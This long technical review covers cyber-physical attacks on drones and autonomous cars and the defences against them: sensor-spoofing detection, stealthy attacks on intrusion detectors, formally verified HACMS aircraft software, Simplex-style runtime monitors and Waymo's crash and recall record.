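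Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, make small deliberate changes to a drone's commands to expose attacks on its sensors. Their method uses sensors known to be secure to compute which measurements are possible without an attack. It then chooses the changes that best separate these from the measurements an attack would produce. If the two sets no longer overlap, detection is guaranteed. The method worked in simulation against stealthy attacks on satellite navigation and LiDAR. It needs the secure sensors because changing the commands alone cannot expose every attack.

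Drones in a group can detect spoofing by comparing their positions, unless an attacker shifts all their satellite positions by the same amount, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) therefore gives some drones an independent position reference, and the others correct themselves from their measured distances to those drones. In 20 simulated runs with eight drones, spoofing shifted the satellite positions by 10.1 m, and the error after recovery was 0.39 m. When all the independent references drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple test detected only 12% of attacks, while a version that used data from before the attack to correct for the drift detected 97%.

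#### Spoofing detection on recorded flights

*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) reports that researchers at East Texas A&M University used records of real flights instead of simulations. Their public dataset contains 96 drone flights, 54 under controlled spoofing and 42 normal. Some attacks used one false location, and others used false locations that changed over time. The researchers held out 22 whole flights for testing, which prevents a model from scoring well just by recognising a flight it has already seen.

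One study compared eight models that classify short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. The models receive data about the drone's movement but no satellite-navigation data, so they have to detect spoofing from its effect on that movement. Models pretrained on other time-series data did best. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% when given ten consecutive readings.

This score balances the share of abnormal sequences that the model catches against the share of its alerts that are correct, so it doesn't directly give the detection rate or the number of false alarms in normal flight. If both shares were 97.5% and the test contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences, the model would raise false alarms on 2.5% of normal sequences. A drone that ran the check once a second would then average 1.5 false alarms a minute in normal flight. The researchers plan to run the checks during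 flight next.

### Checking what cameras and LiDAR report

A physical model of the vehicle can't be used to check whether a truck in a camera image is real. Perception needs other checks, which compare detections over time, across the scene and between sensors. Zhang and colleagues explain that these checks rely on how hard it is to produce a precise false detection in every frame.

One kind of check tests whether an object moves as its class should. If the position of a supposed pedestrian jumps by 3 m between images taken 0.1 s apart, the implied speed is 30 m/s. No person runs that fast, so either the label or the position must be wrong. A false wall easily passes this check because real walls don't move. The check can't test an object that an attack hides before the car first detects it, because the software has no track of the object's motion.

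Other checks use the surroundings or the physics of the sensor. A patch may make a network report an object that doesn't fit the scene. A real truck blocks laser pulses, so a LiDAR scan that shows the road directly behind a detected truck is suspicious. According to Zhang and colleagues, such checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

Comparing camera and LiDAR data can reveal both false and hidden objects. But with only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and it can arise without an attack, such as when fog obscures the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on the LiDAR alone that makes its data dominate the combined result, and another that uses a physical object to fool both sensors. If both sensors miss the object, comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

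The evidence for these checks is much harder to turn into a safety claim than the evidence for drone recovery. An assurance case would need their detection and false-alarm rates on moving vehicles, and their success on recorded images doesn't establish those rates.

### Attackers who know the detector

Control invariants had a perfect detection record until Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, evaded them by keeping falsifications below the alarm thresholds. Their attacks also evaded a detector based on a Kalman filter.

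On real vehicles, these attacks caused the following average deviations over five missions.

| Vehicle | Mission distance | Deviation with control invariants | Deviation with Kalman-filter detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone, ArduCopter software | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m |
| Pixhawk drone, PX4 software | 50 m | 12.5 m | 10 m |
| Sky-viper drone | 50 m | 15 m | 13 m |
| Aion R1 rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m |

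In simulation, the deviation grew almost in proportion to the distance and reached 160 m over 5 km. Attacks that delayed sensor data lengthened missions by about 30% for the real drones and 65% for the rover. Attacks were most dangerous when they began as a drone changed flight modes, because the detectors' predictions were poor at those moments. When attacks began as drones switched to landing, 8 of 15 real missions ended in a crash.

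The attackers could read the vehicle's control data and insert code into its software libraries, which is more access than someone with a radio transmitter beside the road would have. The experiments therefore show that the detectors had large blind spots, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could exploit them.

Smaller thresholds reduce the damage. A much tighter threshold, taken from another rover, cut the deviation in a simulated 50 m mission to 4 m. Dash and colleagues also suggest adjusting thresholds to the flight mode, but warn that very small ones would cause many false alarms.

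Later tests on a simulated drone used adaptive attacks against DeLorean. An attack that gradually increased the falsification moved the drone 3.3 m off its path before the alarm, and one that falsified data intermittently moved it 2.1 m without being detected. The false data also contaminated the records DeLorean relies on, but the errors were small enough for recovery to succeed. A 3.3 m deviation is minor for a drone in open air but would put a car in the next lane.

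Perception checks have the same problem. Xie and colleagues' umbrella patterns evaded one anomaly detector almost completely. A detector's detection rate on attacks that were not designed to evade it is therefore at best an upper estimate of its rate against an attacker who has studied it.

### What false alarms cost a fleet

Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in each minute of driving. A car on a 30-minute trip then has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives 600,000 minutes a day and gets about 6,000 false alarms. If one car in the fleet is attacked each day and the detector always catches the attack, only about one alarm in 6,000 is real.

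To average one false alarm a day, the fleet needs a rate of one per 600,000 minutes of driving. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million minutes, or 30,000 hours, of driving without a false alarm. The tests of control invariants included 220 normal missions, which produced no false alarms. Even if each mission had lasted ten minutes and all the vehicles had the same false-alarm rate, this result would only rule out rates above about 0.14% per minute. At that rate, the fleet would still have about 800 false alarms a day.

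Requiring two checks to agree, as DeLorean's diagnosis does, can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each raised false alarms independently in 1% of minutes, they would agree by chance in 0.01% of minutes, which would reduce the fleet's 6,000 false alarms to 60. But a strong gust can set off both detectors at once, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Slowing down slightly causes a short delay, whereas braking hard on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. In DeLorean's wind tests, needless recoveries lengthened missions by about 1%, compared with more than 10% for the other diagnosis methods. Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. In some experiments with stealthy attacks, the falsified data triggered a drone's emergency landing, and Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker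 could use this to bring a drone down where they choose.

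## Case reports of verified software and safety monitors on research vehicles

Anomaly detectors, recovery software and safety filters all run on the vehicle's computers. In the stealthy-attack experiments by Dash and colleagues, the attackers could insert code into a drone's software. Someone with that access could also turn off a safety filter or send commands straight to the motors. Every guarantee about control assumes that this hasn't happened.

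Engineers have tried to justify the assumption by proving the most critical software correct, and to limit the harm from unproven software by adding a simple monitor that can overrule it. Most of the evidence comes from reports on single research vehicles. Such a report can show that the parts worked together on a physical machine at least once, with expert staff. It can't provide a failure rate, and it is weak evidence of how an ordinary company would fare with the same methods.

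### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, a team led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins rebuilt the software of two aircraft as part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. One aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 m long that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

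Each aircraft has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and controls the motors or rotors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. A red team (professional attackers hired to test the defences) examined both aircraft before the rebuild. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the quadcopter easily and into the helicopter within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

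#### The kernel and the generated code

The rebuilt mission computers run on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel controls which memory and devices each program may use. seL4's developers used a theorem prover to show that the code does exactly what its specification requires. They also proved that no component can gain more access than the designer's policy gives it, or change data without permission. If an attacker takes over the camera software, the kernel therefore keeps them from reaching the encryption keys.

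The helicopter's mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ code on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as one component on seL4. This step adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can still reach everything in it. The engineers then split the software into separate components with restricted communication between them, and rewrote the most critical ones in the language Ivory.

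The Ivory language rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array, and compiles to C. Another tool uses a formal model of the whole design to generate the code that connects the components. Engineers can therefore analyse the model, for example to prove that the aircraft ignores commands from a ground station that lacks the necessary authority, and then build the software from the same model.

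#### What the red team was given and what it achieved

The red team had the design documents, source code, binaries and analysis results. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the team tried for six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The team then received full control of the virtual machine that ran the camera software, but could not get from there into the rest of the system. In February 2017, the team repeated the test in flight with people on board, and the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

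Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes two attacks planned for the final demonstration, and Cofer and colleagues confirm that both failed against the new software. One used an infected device, plugged in in place of the data recorder's usual USB drive, to disable the camera. This worked on the old software, but on the new software the virus stayed inside the data recorder's virtual machine.

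For the other attack, Boeing altered the camera software to report false coordinates. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point the camera is aimed at, and the false point was outside its permitted area. A separate component compared the helicopter's own position and velocity with the boundary and kept it inside.

Isolation between components could not have stopped the false coordinates, because the camera software was allowed to send coordinates and sent them in the right format. A perception network that outputs the wrong distance to a truck causes the same kind of problem. Only checking the vehicle's next action against other data can catch such errors.

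In the quadcopter's demonstration in April 2017, attackers got into the camera's virtual machine through its Wi-Fi link. When the drone ran insecure software, they took it over and landed it where they wanted, but against the rebuilt software they managed only to crash the virtual machine. The drone kept flying, and its operator restarted the camera within seconds.

The red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the rebuild also added an ordinary security measure, partly in response to the red team's first assessment: a check that commands come from an authenticated ground station. Six weeks without a successful attack also can't rule out a flaw that takes longer to find. The proofs are stronger evidence against such flaws, since they exclude whole classes of them however long an attacker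 searches. The red team's work is most useful as a test of the assumptions behind the proofs.

#### What the proofs left out

Much of the helicopter's software remained unproven in 2017.

| Part of the helicopter | Software in the final version | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer, kernel | seL4 | Proofs of correctness and isolation |
| Mission computer, flight functions | Ivory | No memory errors, but no full proof of correctness |
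| Mission computer, camera and data recorder | Mostly old code on Linux | None, but isolated by seL4 |
| Flight computer, operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product | No formal proof |
| Flight computer, route following and input/output | Ivory | No memory errors, but no full proof of correctness |
| Flight computer, innermost control loop | Old C code | No formal proof |

Cofer and colleagues considered VxWorks acceptable on the flight computer because the mission computer shields that computer from the outside world. The software that keeps the helicopter stable was therefore not itself verified.

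Some public statements claimed more than the proofs showed. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes a claim that the team had proved that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the step from the kernel proofs to the security of the whole aircraft as informal, and notes that the proofs don't cover information leaks through timing. It also lists the full set of kernel proofs only for a type of ARM processor, whereas the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor. The strongest proofs therefore apparently didn't apply to the version of seL4 that flew on it.

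The team also assumed that authorised users may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker who steals a user's identity can defeat the protection. It assumed that attackers can always jam the radio link. The kernel proofs do not cover attacks that exploit hardware faults.

False sensor data is the most important omission for a vehicle with learned perception, because verified software can correctly compute a wrong command from a wrong measurement. The helicopter's software uses weaker stabilising control on the ground than in the air. In Boeing's simulator, the helicopter could lose control if the software wrongly registered it as being on the ground during flight. The team generated a verified version of the component that decides whether the helicopter is on the ground, and in simulation it handled an attack that caused an arithmetic error. But it would presumably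 still give the wrong answer if its sensors falsely reported contact with the ground.

#### From HACMS to PROVERS

The project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. That figure includes developing the tools, so it isn't the cost of converting a second helicopter. Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, which is some evidence that others can use the methods without relying entirely on their inventors, although the researchers were there to help.

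DARPA reports that it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The same industrial team led a follow-on programme, CASE. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, CASE produced a framework for starting and configuring seL4 systems with verified software. This addresses a gap in HACMS, where the corresponding proof covered only a model of the start-up program.

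The current programme, PROVERS, aims to make such tools usable by engineers who aren't experts in formal methods. Its team builds components in Rust, a widely used language that prevents many memory errors, and can deploy them on Linux or seL4 from one design model (Hardin, 2025). Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, reported a first integration of seL4 with its existing mission software for groups of drones. The software ran unmodified in a virtual machine, with real computing hardware connected to a simulation. This corresponds to the first step of the helicopter's conversion, so most of the security benefit is still to come.

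By May 2026, Collins Aerospace (2026) was also using large language models to draft specifications for parsers, the programs that read incoming data, which attackers often exploit. A specification is shorter than the code and easier for a person to check. But if nobody notices an error in the specification, a proof will only show that the code has the same error.

Adoption of formal methods remains limited in defence and aerospace, where companies still face barriers, although large technology companies use these methods at scale (Cofer, 2026, *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems*). Verified software may also need additional protection. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring if either is used alone.

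### The Simplex architecture

Proving a large neural network correct is usually impossible, so runtime assurance supervises it in operation. The classic design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early report on it. Simplex has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the system safe.

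In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's 2001 argument that reliability depends less on many different versions of a component than on one simple, reliable core. Some aviation systems already used the idea. Sha (2008) describes an autopilot certified to the highest safety level that takes its steering commands from a guidance system certified only to a lower one.

#### When to switch

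The switch must act while the simple controller can still recover. de Niz (2019), in *Formal Methods of Assurance for CPS*, defines the enforceable states as the harmless states from which at least one action leads to another enforceable state by the next decision. For the stopping car, these states form the safe set, with an allowance for the time between decisions. The monitor is a safety filter that keeps the system in this set.

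Suppose the trusted controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the complex controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next decision, the car will be 2 m closer to the truck and travelling at 20.2 m/s, and will need 40.8 m to stop. The monitor must therefore refuse the request if the current gap is below 42.8 m. If the trusted controller could brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor would have to refuse at any gap below 70 m. The weaker the trusted controller's braking, the more the monitor must restrict the complex controller, even if the complex controller never makes a mistake.

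The monitor must also act on time. If another program keeps the processor busy, a correct braking command may arrive too late. In de Niz's design, a small verified program beneath the operating system protects the monitor's memory and timing, and sends a safe default command if the complex software hasn't responded by its deadline. De Niz demonstrated in a drone simulation that this works even if the operating system crashes.

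A related method deals with attackers who have taken over the controller undetected. The drone restarts its control software from a clean copy at regular intervals, then uses a trusted controller to stabilise itself. The interval must be short enough that malicious commands can't push the drone beyond recovery. For a car 80 m from the truck at 20 m/s, malicious software accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave only about 1.3 seconds before the car could no longer avoid a collision. The team tested the method on a drone, but its design assumes that the controller has access to the full state, which learned perception puts in doubt.

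#### Why the monitor needs its own measurements

A monitor that uses the network's estimate of the gap is subject to the network's errors. If the estimate is 10 m too long, the monitor switches to the trusted controller when the real gap is already 10 m too short, even though the switching rule and the controller both work as proved. A monitor with its own accurate radar measurement would switch in time.

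De Niz states the general principle that trusted components must not depend on untrusted ones. Running a trusted component as a separate program doesn't make it independent if it uses the same camera as the untrusted one, because glare or a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

Independent sensors are often less capable, so the vehicle may have to slow down before it can rely on them. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) gives an example of a vehicle that detects obstacles at 20 m with LiDAR and at 5 m with sonar, and can brake at 10 m/s². It may travel at up to 20 m/s with LiDAR but only 10 m/s with sonar. If the LiDAR fails, the vehicle brakes immediately and relies on the sonar once it has slowed to 10 m/s.

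Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s takes 15 m, so an obstacle that was just out of LiDAR range is then 5 m away. That is both the sonar's range and the remaining stopping distance, so any delay would cause a collision. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², the two speed limits would be about 14 and 7 m/s. The example also assumes that the vehicle detects the LiDAR failure, but a LiDAR spoofed into reporting an empty road gives no sign of failure.

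### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tested runtime assurance on vehicles with learned components. After the 18-month first phase, DARPA (2020) reported progress on air, land and underwater platforms, with evaluation teams from Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army. Boeing's test case was an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, the same task as in the TaxiNet proofs.

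Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins and its partners supervised the network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three monitors estimate this distance without a neural network:

- The satellite-navigation monitor adds up the measured velocity over time.
- The vision monitor looks for the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
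- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and takes over when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor whose estimate is currently the most reliable. A decision component then predicts where the aircraft could come to a stop, and lets it continue normally, slows it down or halts it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft has to stop on the runway less often. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

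To test the system, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. These were selected examples with no success rate, so they show that the monitors can catch such errors but not how often they would miss one.

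The monitors are also not fully independent of the network or of one another. The vision monitor and the network both use camera images, so one blocked lens could disable both. The satellite-navigation monitor's estimate drifts, because even a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds up to 3 m in 30 seconds. The system corrects this drift with the vision monitor's estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from an estimate by one of the other two. An error in the conventional vision software could therefore spread to all three monitors. Proofs about how the selector chooses among the estimates don't rule this out, because they don't cover whether the estimates are right.

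Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because a painted line is easy to find by conventional means and an aircraft on the ground can stop. Finding an overturned truck without a learned component is harder, although radar or LiDAR can detect that something is there. The programme's next test case was collision avoidance in the air, where an aeroplane cannot stop.

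Even with monitors at runtime, developers still need to look for errors beforehand, because fixing them leaves the monitors fewer failures to catch. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* used a tool that searches simulated runway scenes for failures of Boeing's network, diagnoses them and helps retrain the network.

Boeing has since continued with people in the loop. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports tests of a learned taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan, in a project with the European aviation regulator. Boeing (2025) and NASA tested an automatic taxiing concept in which pilots would monitor the aircraft constantly, as they do with an autopilot.

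### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

With supervision, engineers can test learned controllers that nobody has verified, including in fast and dangerous manoeuvres. In September 2023, software trained by machine learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air.

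The test team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. At that speed, they would cover this distance in 1.1 seconds. Automatic limits are essential because a human supervisor would have almost no time to correct a mistake.

FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software during testing, and that the learned agents followed all the training rules. Fully verifying every version of the software would be very slow. With runtime assurance, engineers can instead verify the trusted limits once and leave them unchanged.

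If a limit or a pilot overrides the agent whenever it is about to break a rule, a clean record reflects the supervision as well as the agent. Judging the agent itself would require knowing the number of interventions per hour of flight. The tests also concerned learned flight decisions, so they are weak evidence about learned perception.

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to test the same combination of a learned controller and runtime assurance on a smaller scale, for the task of inspecting spacecraft. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, report that Boeing took a learned system for avoiding other aircraft from simulation to a full-scale aeroplane. They stress the enormous effort of integrating it, which a company would face again with each new type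 of aircraft.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has saved lives in regular service, though it uses no learned perception. It protects pilots who lose consciousness or don't notice that they are flying towards the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It applies the Simplex switching rule, with the pilot as the untrusted controller, and takes over if the pilot hasn't reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

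The US Air Force has used the system since 2014 and credits it with saving several aircraft and their pilots. These cases are better evidence than a demonstration because nobody arranged the emergencies to suit the system. But a count of saves doesn't include the times when the system acted too late or unnecessarily, so it isn't a success rate.

The record also doesn't transfer easily to cars. Mountains don't move, so the aircraft system can rely on a map and needs only the aircraft's position and motion. A car's monitor has to detect obstacles that aren't on any map, such as a broken-down truck. It also has to intervene much more selectively, because cars routinely pass within a metre or two of things they must not hit, whereas pilots rarely have a good reason to fly within seconds of the ground.

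*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies machine learning to the avoidance system itself, using a simulated jet. A learned system might find better escape manoeuvres than a fixed rule. But it would need its own assurance, because the Simplex argument holds only if the component that takes over in an emergency is simple enough to verify.

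## The record of vehicles in everyday use

A count of crashes means little without the distance driven. Crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Unlike its competitors, it publishes its driverless mileage, so most of the crash rates anyone can calculate for driverless cars in ordinary traffic are Waymo's.

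### How many miles a safety claim needs

If the probability of a fatal crash is F in each mile, a fleet has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−Fn), of driving n miles without one. This falls to 5% when Fn is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have had at least one fatal crash with more than 95% probability, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate for a fleet that has had none.

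Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to calculate how far driverless cars would have to be tested. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate that low to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

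At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's driverless fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, according to Waymo.

But the simple calculation applies only when there have been no deaths. *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, in City Journal, counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles, though neither killed anyone riding in the Waymo car. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 3.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo could be much safer than the 2013 average or clearly worse. Waymo also considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

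Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Kalra and Paddock give a rate for human drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving vehicles do not exceed that rate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes every crash in which anyone was reportedly injured, whoever was at fault. Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

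The human figure comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
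| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Almost half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end crashes, and the driverless car is probably the one in front in most of them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports on driverless cars from several companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could raise this ratio by causing more drivers to run into them, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

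#### How much the adjustments matter

The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

Empty cars are another possible source of bias. A human-driven car always carries at least one person who can get hurt, but about half of the driverless cars in Jang's crashes had nobody on board. Somebody was injured in 44% of the crashes with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one, or 28% overall. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and the same ratio applied, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04, which is still about 59% below the uncorrected human rate. This estimate is rough, because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them in route and time of day. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment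 in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

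The two analyses differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both can be right. But the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 per million miles, is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix, so its San Francisco result depends heavily on how well that benchmark fits the streets where Waymo drives.

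#### The choice of human driver

All these comparisons use the average for human drivers, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A New York report by Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program instead compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. According to a City Journal opinion piece attacking the report, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and the New York drivers had 2.15.

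In the report, Waymo had a higher rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than the professional drivers did. Waymo had 3 such crashes in 220 million miles (0.014 per million miles), and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles (0.009 per million miles). The confidence intervals overlap, so these numbers don't show which is safer.

The New York rate is also far below Waymo's own benchmark, in which ordinary drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 23 times as many. Driving skill can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The two sources probably define serious injuries differently, in which case comparing Waymo's 3 crashes with New York's 16 means very little.

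#### Roads and companies outside the comparison

The 82% figure applies only to surface streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The human data also don't allow an adjustment for time of day.

The figure also can't be extended to other companies. The federal database contains their crashes but not their mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that without mileage, researchers can't calculate crash rates or compare companies' technology. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but people outside the companies can't tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

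### Which part of the system failed

Crash rates show how often something goes wrong, but not why. Recalls and investigations are more useful for finding causes, though they rely largely on the company's own diagnosis.

#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, noted that construction and police activity can differ on freeways and that collisions there are more severe, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

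Construction zones became a problem within half a year. In April 2026, Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into construction zones six times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and resumed the rides in July after changing the software.

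Waymo cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the later recall filings, counts eight cars that did so between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere. None of the 11 entries caused a collision, so they don't appear in any crash rate.

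Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the spring incidents may have happened because its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in the driving rules and the second a fault in perception. For the autumn incidents, Tiền Phong reports that the cars did not correctly recognise closed lanes, which suggests a perception fault.

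However, it is perception in a broad sense, because a network could locate every cone to within a centimetre and still not recognise that a row of them closes the lane. A bound on position error, like the 3 m allowance for the stopping car, would not prevent such an incident, even though it would hold throughout.

The ban also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on 6 November while they were slowing traffic. Waymo has not published a diagnosis. The car evidently avoided hitting the patrol vehicles, so it may well have detected them but failed to treat them as a signal to stay behind.

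#### Water, school buses and a hidden police officer

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed down but didn't stop when it came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its perception worked, but its rule for responding was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting water that might be impassable.

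With the school buses, too, the main fault was in the cars' rules, specifically the one for when to set off again. American law requires drivers to wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on before the bus had finished, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This description doesn't suggest that the cars overlooked the buses.

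In May 2026, a Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at an intersection and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once that traffic had cleared, the car set off without permission, because its software hadn't kept the officer's command in force while the officer was hidden, and hit a vehicle that had been out of its view. Software could keep such a signal in memory, as most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested do with traffic signs.

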